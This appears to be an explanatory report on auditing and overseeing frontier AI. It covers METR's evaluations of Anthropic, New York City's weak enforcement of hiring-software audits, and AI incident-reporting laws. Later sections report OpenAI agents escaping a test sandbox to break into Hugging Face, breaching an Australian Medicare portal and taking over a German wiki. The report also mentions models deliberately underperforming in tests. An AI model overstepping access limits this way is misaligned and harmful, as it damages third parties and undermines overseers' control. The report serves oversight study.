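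The paper estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time for organisations that specialise in testing frontier AI for safety. Some of its authors belong to these organisations and would benefit from a rule requiring audits. They had also experienced the restrictions first-hand, which outsiders rarely see because the contracts are confidential.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make clear how much a reader can conclude from an audit. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

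| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's internal workings, full safety documents, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
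| 3, high | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring or collusion among several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, with inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible as of January 2026. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. Neither level 1 nor level 2 can reliably detect deliberate deception, which PIP used to get past its certifier.

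Evaluations by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, show how much an auditor may have to take on trust. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that when it tested GPT-5 before release, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Asking the developer such questions is sensible, but if OpenAI had answered falsely, METR's confidence would have been misplaced.

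Access has improved a good deal since then. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR has had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information about how the companies use them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices.

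The following month METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it for more than eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. That is roughly six months of one person's work, compared with about four for the outside review of DeepMind's safety case. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

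Readers can't check that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. Typical access at level 2 includes records of how a company allocates computing power.

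METR's access still gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close to two the company thought the speedup was.

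In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Unlike Gujarat's regulator, which could respond to a bad audit by cutting off a factory's electricity, METR can publish its disagreement but cannot make Anthropic change anything.

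### Right about the model and wrong about the company

An accurate audit of one model can still be misleading about the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. A developer has many models and versions, so an auditor might approve the public chatbot while employees use a more capable internal model with broader permissions. The company might later give the audited model a new tool or loosen a filter. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside software that breaks a task into innocent-looking steps. Good security on the public product is of little use if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly protected server and run the model without safeguards.

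The auditor in these cases may have done everything the contract required, but a customer or regulator mistakes "this version passed our tests" for "this company is safe". The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole company, state the exact conditions under which their conclusions hold, and withdraw those conclusions when the conditions change. Auditing would then require continuous work in a field with few staff.

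An auditor with access to the right model still needs a test that measures the right thing, and such tests are getting harder to write. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of how long a task AI models can complete. METR rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. The length of task that the best models succeed at half the time has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. If the trend continues, that length will triple in six months, so an accurate audit can be badly out of date by then.

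The measurements also become more expensive as the tasks get longer. To time ten people on a 27-hour task, an evaluator must pay for 270 hours of skilled work for one data point on the difficulty scale. Shorter tasks are cheaper but stop being informative once the best models solve nearly all of them.

Another difficulty, besides cost, is that a computer can check whether a program runs but not whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are some evidence that current models have weak judgement, but they rest partly on the opinions of METR's own employees, and another evaluator might grade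 the same work differently.

A low score is especially hard to interpret. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour found in a test gives only a lower bound on the harm a system could do. If a model fails a dangerous task, a more skilled tester might have got it to succeed, or the model might have underperformed on purpose. An AI evaluator who finds nothing therefore has to argue that the search was good enough, whereas a pollution auditor's clean sample is direct evidence that the water was clean at that time and place.

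### Who pays the auditor, and who grants access

In financial auditing, the company being audited pays the auditor, and this model has failed even at large and prestigious firms. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Strict auditing would have put both payments at risk. Brundage and colleagues warn that making the fee independent of the result is not enough protection, because the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring the next contract.

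AI evaluators get their money partly from philanthropy and partly from the developers they assess. The paper lists several alternatives, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. It recommends none of them yet because there is so little evidence, but it calls for progress on the question by the end of 2026. Insurers have an interest in accuracy because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but only for harms that could lead to a claim, which may exclude some of the worst ones.

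Refusing the company's money does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. METR also needs access, which Anthropic can end. Bot Mutiny notes that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR also disclosed that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's contribution.

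So far METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May 2026 and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later. This is encouraging, but it concerns one evaluator and a company that had volunteered for the review, and companies that expect harsh findings can choose not to invite a reviewer.

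A scheme like Gujarat's would reduce the company's control over its audit. A public body or an industry fund could pay evaluators, assign them to developers and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. Funding may be the easiest part to arrange. Random assignment would be difficult because there are so few specialists, and many of them work on only one kind of risk, such as biological weapons or deception. Developers would also have to trust evaluators they didn't choose with confidential information.

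Back-checks would also be harder to run on an AI model than on a chimney, which two engineers can measure ten days apart with the same kind of instrument. The developer may change the model between the two tests, and evaluators often disagree about what counts as a dangerous result. The developer would have to preserve the exact version that the first team tested. A back-check scheme could begin with automated tests, which a second team can rerun on a random sample, and leave out questions that depend on expert judgement. This would catch invented or carelessly recorded results, but not a badly chosen test.

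### Would reputation, standards or liability be enough?

Defenders of private auditing can reply that auditors have other reasons to be honest. An auditor known for false reports should lose business, professional bodies can set standards and expel those who break them, and people harmed by a negligent audit can sue. Duflo and colleagues found some support for this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy seemed able to charge higher prices. They expect reputation to matter more in markets with a few large audit firms, which have more to lose, but American experience makes them doubt that it is enough without a regulator.

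Reputation encourages auditors to be accurate only if the people choosing them want accuracy. Most plants in Gujarat wanted a report that would keep the regulator away, so a reputation for leniency helped an auditor. Arthur Andersen had a great deal to lose and still failed at Enron. METR is in a better position because it depends less on being hired by the companies it assesses and more on being believed by everyone else, so being seen to go easy on a developer would damage it.

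Professional standards did not prevent false reports in Gujarat, even though the scheme required qualified staff, regular recertification and rotation of auditors. At PIP, the rules did not generally require the one test that would have exposed the fraud. Standards work better when they require evidence that the audited company can't prepare in advance. After Enron, the United States created a board to inspect financial auditors' work, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. The U.S. board's inspections have repeatedly found audits that followed procedure too mechanically to reliably catch deeper problems. Such a body could also come under the influence of the auditors it inspects.

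Legal liability works slowly and unpredictably. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, while an appeal court in Paris found the company negligent in 2021, eleven years after French inspectors discovered the silicone. Someone who sues an AI auditor would also have to show that a better audit would have revealed the danger and that the developer would have acted on it. The threat of a lawsuit may still make auditors more careful, or may lead them to promise less in their reports.

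All three forms of discipline depend on someone finding out that a report was false. Gujarat's regulator already had the power to strike off dishonest auditors, but without a second measurement it could not easily tell which ones they were. Readers of AI evaluations are in a similar position. Brundage and colleagues found that published evaluations often leave out so much detail that they are nearly impossible to verify independently. An AI evaluator can earn trust by disclosing its conflicts of interest and criticising the companies that give it access, but it has few ways yet to build a public record of having been right.

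## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring software?

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain hiring software have had to publish yearly audits of it. Outsiders can compare dozens of these AI audits and see how a city agency enforces the requirement. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a Cornell-based study, the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

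The city council passed Local Law 144 on 10 November 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned, according to the certified text of New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also enforces rules on prices, subscriptions and wages, wrote the law's detailed rules and enforces them. It delayed the start twice before the law took effect on 5 July 2023.

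### What employers must publish

An employer that uses a covered tool to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that software will assess them. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants the tool selected, and divides it by the highest rate of any group. The result is called the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.35/0.50, or 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to suspect discrimination and investigate.

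Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose software selects women at half the rate of men can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.5. The city agency can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for skipping the audit or hiding the results, but the law gives it no authority over bias. That authority belongs mainly to a federal agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which usually has to wait for a complaint. The city's lawmakers were relying on publicity, expecting job seekers to avoid employers with bad results and employers to choose fairer software.

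### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the agency's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose an employer gives equal weight to a software score, an interview and a work sample. The law doesn't apply, because the score counts for no more than the interview does. If the employer raises the score's weight to 40 percent and lowers the other two to 30, the law requires an audit. Two companies can therefore use the same product and have different duties, and outsiders can't see the difference. Few recruiters write down such weights, so whether the law applies depends heavily on how the employer describes its own process.

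Employers don't have to report that they have considered the question or send their audits to the agency. The agency therefore began without a list of the employers it was supposed to oversee.

### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students tried to find the audits as a job seeker would. They searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

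The study doesn't establish how many of the 95 percent of employers without a visible audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, might have decided that its software is not covered, or might never have heard of the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have an audit that it decided not to publish or posted somewhere hard to find. Some of these employers would be violating the law and others would not. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an observer can count the employers who comply but not those who don't.

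Fourteen audits would mean full compliance if only 14 of the 267 employers used covered tools. If a fifth of the 267 did, about 26 percent complied, and if four fifths did, fewer than 7 percent. The researchers wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That could count as a success for the law, though applicants there would not know about it.

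The employers in the sample were mostly ones that hire Cornell graduates. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Neither limitation affects the main point, because an inspector who repeated the search with more time would still not know what a missing audit meant.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and publishing a bad audit would give plaintiffs evidence. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This evidence is testimony rather than a count, but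 it is what we would expect if employers mostly publish favorable results.

### What the published audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The team included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. They found 116 audits in 44 reports after hundreds of hours of searching. The audits covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

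In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Several audits left out far more applicants than they included. To see how much this could matter, let n be the number of women known to have applied, s the number of them selected, and x the number of applicants whose sex is unknown. If all the unknown applicants were women, the true selection rate for women would lie between

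s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and the auditor left out 20 people. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, women's selection rate would be 45 of 120, or 37.5 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If only ten were rejected women, the ratio would be about 0.82, still above the threshold.

Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70 percent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28 percent could be. The 70 percent figure is too pessimistic for the market as a whole, because the calculation assigns the same missing people to each group in turn. Many of the audits can't rule out discrimination, even where the published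 ratio is well above 0.8, though neither figure shows that a tool discriminates.

Other audits used data that had little to do with real applicants. Employers may use "test data" when they have too few real records, and 16 percent of the reports did. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't differ between groups on average, so such an audit will tend to find no bias even if the software is biased. Employers may also pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool, so the audit on an employer's website may include few or none of its own applicants.

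Even with complete data, the required measure can miss disparities in who gets interviewed. For software that scores applicants, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 percent could publish nearly equal figures for men and women and still interview almost no women.

In 53 percent of the published audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386 in the Cornell study, since a single report can contain dozens of ratios. One low ratio among dozens may be due to chance, but readers could not easily tell chance from bias. In 62 percent of the audits, it was also unclear which job the tool was for.

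The law allowed most of these weaknesses. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old rules there. One auditor's reports stated whether each tool had "passed" various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no tool that had failed.

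### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The agency relied mainly on complaints, and it received hardly any. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post and so a weak source, reports two in two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's hotline, with complaints about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency. The blog post says there were 12 calls. If that is right, the sample is so small that the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 95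 percent. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt, 2026) reports that in one call, the hotline told the tester to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

A working hotline would have given the agency more information, but probably not much more. An applicant can complain about a missing audit only if they know that the employer uses software, that the software outweighs every other criterion, and that the law exists. The applicants most likely to have a grievance are those the software rejected before they spoke to anyone.

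The agency also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

The agency had access to the skills it seemed to lack. It had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but DLA Piper reports that it used neither. Hiring statisticians might not have helped if the agency didn't consult them either.

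The choice of companies was also a problem. The agency took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the ACLU, so it relied on searches by students and volunteers. Those publications could only list employers that had posted something, so a company that used covered software and published nothing was less likely to be reviewed than one that had tried to comply.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The firm carried out the audits in about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Still, their account of the review of the 32 companies agrees with the law firm's, and according to both, the agency rarely went looking for violations.

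Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the agency no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's office concluded that the agency had this power but rarely used it. Both may be partly right, since the agency can perhaps open a case without a complaint but has no routine way to make every employer disclose its software.

### The agency's reply and the changes of 2026

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, technical advice from the city's technology office, and interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them,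 or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

A consumer agency has many laws to enforce, and some of its other cases bring workers far more money, so an official with few staff could reasonably assign them to wage cases first. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the city recovered $131.5 million from DoorDash for its couriers, about 240 times the largest fine an employer could pay in a year for one continuing violation of Local Law 144.

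The claim about non-compliance is much weaker. An agency that doesn't know who is covered, receives almost no complaints and misses most of the problems in the audits it reads would see little evidence of non-compliance whether or not employers were complying. The agency rejected the recommendations most likely to produce that evidence.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the agency's budget and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In a speech reported in October by The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine emphasised using existing laws against AI companies. New York City Council's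 *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

More staff will ease the agency's shortage of time only if it assigns some of them to hiring software. The new research division helped win the DoorDash money, and Law360 describes the division's future work as wage and hour enforcement. The agency also lacks a list of covered employers, which extra staff can't supply. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send each audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old versions. That would make the published audits easier to check. To reach employers that publish nothing, the city would also need to make them declare which hiring tools they use and why they think the law doesn't apply, so that investigators could check those claims.

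### What it took to expose the problem

The public learned how weak the enforcement was because a second overseer checked the first. The Comptroller's office is part of the state government, so it was independent of the city agency it examined. It could interview the agency's staff and read its files, which the Cornell and ACLU researchers could not. Its review of the 32 companies worked much like a back-check in Gujarat. Without that review, finding one problem among the 32 companies would have looked like a sign that employers were obeying the law.

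This kind of check is slow. The Comptroller's report appeared almost two and a half years after the law took effect, and applicants had been dealing with the software all that time. The agency was also free to refuse recommendations it disliked. The Comptroller had made earlier recommendations in 2023, in an audit of the city government's own use of AI, and by April 2026 the city had only partly carried them out, according to City & State (2026).

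## What must happen after an incident report is filed?

New York City's consumer agency waited for complaints about hiring software and received hardly any. Incident reporting laws are meant to avoid that problem by requiring companies to report serious harm caused by their AI systems. Somebody in government must then read the reports and act on them, but lawmakers have written much less about that part.

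### Four parts of a duty, five jobs for the recipient

A reporting duty specifies who receives the report, what kind of event a company must report, how long the company has to report it, and what happens to a company that doesn't. If any of these parts is weak, reports can go missing. Without a deadline, for instance, a company can put off telling anyone until it has finished its own investigation.

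The recipient must decide how urgent the report is (triage), find the cause of the incident, compare the report with others, order a remedy or pass the case to someone who can, and warn others. A company can meet its duty to report even if the recipient does none of this.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses national arrangements for AI safety, with separate criteria for reporting incidents and handling them. A legal duty to report satisfies the first, and published official records of handling specific incidents satisfy the second.

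Under California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. That may be enough for triage, but to find the cause, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). The paper recommends that developers keep this material and hand it over on request, but the reporting section of SB 53 doesn't give the report's recipient the power to request it.

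### What the laws require

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can forward a report to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but the reporting section doesn't require it to investigate, look for patterns or warn anyone, and doesn't authorize it to order a fix. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

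Developers and the public can file reports through a state portal, available on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The statute sets no staffing level for reading them. Ten months after the law took effect, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed how to triage incident information among the design choices facing California. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the paper, has since joined Cal OES, so the office has at least some specialist knowledge.

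New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement described a 72-hour reporting deadline, a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). An earlier version tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

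The European Union's AI Act imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it.

| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty | What the recipient must do |
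|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | Review developers' reports; publish a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | New office in New York's financial regulator | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Issue annual reports |
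| AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Set by each member state | Take appropriate measures within 7 days |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Not specified in the article |

Article 73 has the most detailed requirements for what the recipient of a report must do. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and because the EU has postponed the rules that define them, it will probably cover few systems before December 2027. As of May 2026, only California and the EU required AI-specific incident reports, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

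Readers can't yet judge any of these systems by how many reports it receives. California's first summary is not due until January 2027, and neither Article 73 nor Article 55 requires the authorities to publish a count.

### An incident that California didn't need to hear about

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing and disclosed the link, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

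At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and certain kinds of deception by a model outside a safety evaluation. Nobody was hurt, and the models were in an evaluation when they escaped. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

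California had an office, a portal and a deadline for this incident, but the office had no duty to act. The overseer was therefore absent in the sense used here, even though the office formally existed.

Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission. Their report covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They learned a good deal about what the agents did. But a company that can exclude its own response from an investigation has some of the influence it would have over a captured overseer, even if the investigators are honest.

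The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A narrow trigger limits how many reports someone has to read. OpenAI's later search for similar events covered "billions" of agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If one run in ten million involved something reportable, each billion runs would produce 100 reports. But a law can require reports of events less serious than a death without requiring them for every anomaly.

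### What falls below the trigger

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, explain why the gap in California was predictable. They drew up eight criteria for deciding which incidents deserve an international response, then applied them to ten real or structured cases. Five warranted escalation, two a lower-level alert and three no action. They chose and classified the cases themselves, so these numbers don't measure how often real rules fail. The exercise was more useful for finding where a rule stops working.

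Some incident reporting rules depend on harm having already happened. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may discover the theft within hours but be unable to see what the thief does next. Under SB 53, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU Act also defines serious incidents mostly by harm that has occurred. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require governments to report a single case of smallpox immediately, because waiting for an outbreak would use up the time in which they could prevent one.

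Another gap is the handling of small, related incidents. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fault that harmed one person at each of 100 companies would stay below that threshold at every company. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to add up technology failures that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues found no such provision in SB 53 and no working equivalent in the AI Act.

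Near misses go unreported for a similar reason. They reveal a weakness without causing the harm, which makes them the least harmful warning available, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a general requirement that companies report them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests encouraging companies to report them by offering liability protection or regulatory credit.

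Some harms don't happen at a particular moment. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An agency can't receive an incident report for each conversation. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing from banks' fraud monitoring, where firms agree on categories, measure a normal rate and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set limit. AI companies would have to count the same things in the same way, which they don't do now.

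OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Newsom also announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

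### How Australia found out

The breach of an Australian government website shows what can happen without a dedicated AI reporting duty. An internal OpenAI model, acting as an agent to research medical spending, got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. The following timeline draws on documents tabled in parliament, as summarised by Information Age, and on Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

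| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing earlier runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency |
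| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and senior cybersecurity officials have heard |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to tell the Australian government. The government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office and five more to tell the public, 97 days after the breach. Faster handling within the government could therefore have saved at most 14 days, while telling the government as soon as OpenAI recorded the breach could have saved up to 29. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

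Services Australia's staff had started fixing the portal by 14 September, before they had confirmed the weakness. But the agency took 12 days to contact OpenAI for details, even though the company's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which might have known what to ask, found out nine days after the email. A reporting duty needs one known recipient that can quickly bring in others, and Australia had to work out that arrangement during the incident.

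The consequences seem to have been limited. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed public and non-public files. Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Three other government systems were potentially affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). OpenAI later apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). The Australian government plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

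If Australia had copied SB 53's 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. OpenAI would probably not have had to report at all if Australia had also copied SB 53's trigger, since nobody is known to have been injured.

### What companies disclose by choice

OpenAI has since disclosed many more incidents than any law required. By 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Researchers and other companies can learn from these accounts, and a company that feared punishment for every report might have published fewer.

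OpenAI still chose what to publish and when. Its agents had taken over a German wiki in May, and CTech reported that the company did not discuss this publicly until Reuters revealed it in September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI said it had considered the incident similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised a framework, but some safety researchers doubted that a voluntary one would be enough.

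Without a standard, comparisons between companies are misleading. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI might have had none, missed them or kept quiet about them. Meta later disclosed an incident. A law that rewards companies for filing few reports would favour those that looked least carefully for incidents.

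### Aviation and road safety

American aviation has a reporting system that pilots trust. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

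The Aviation Safety Reporting System was set up in 1976 to pass on such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend pilots' licences, pays for it, but NASA runs it. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. At least two analysts read each report, may phone the reporter for details, and then remove identifying details. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards and add selected reports to a public database. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

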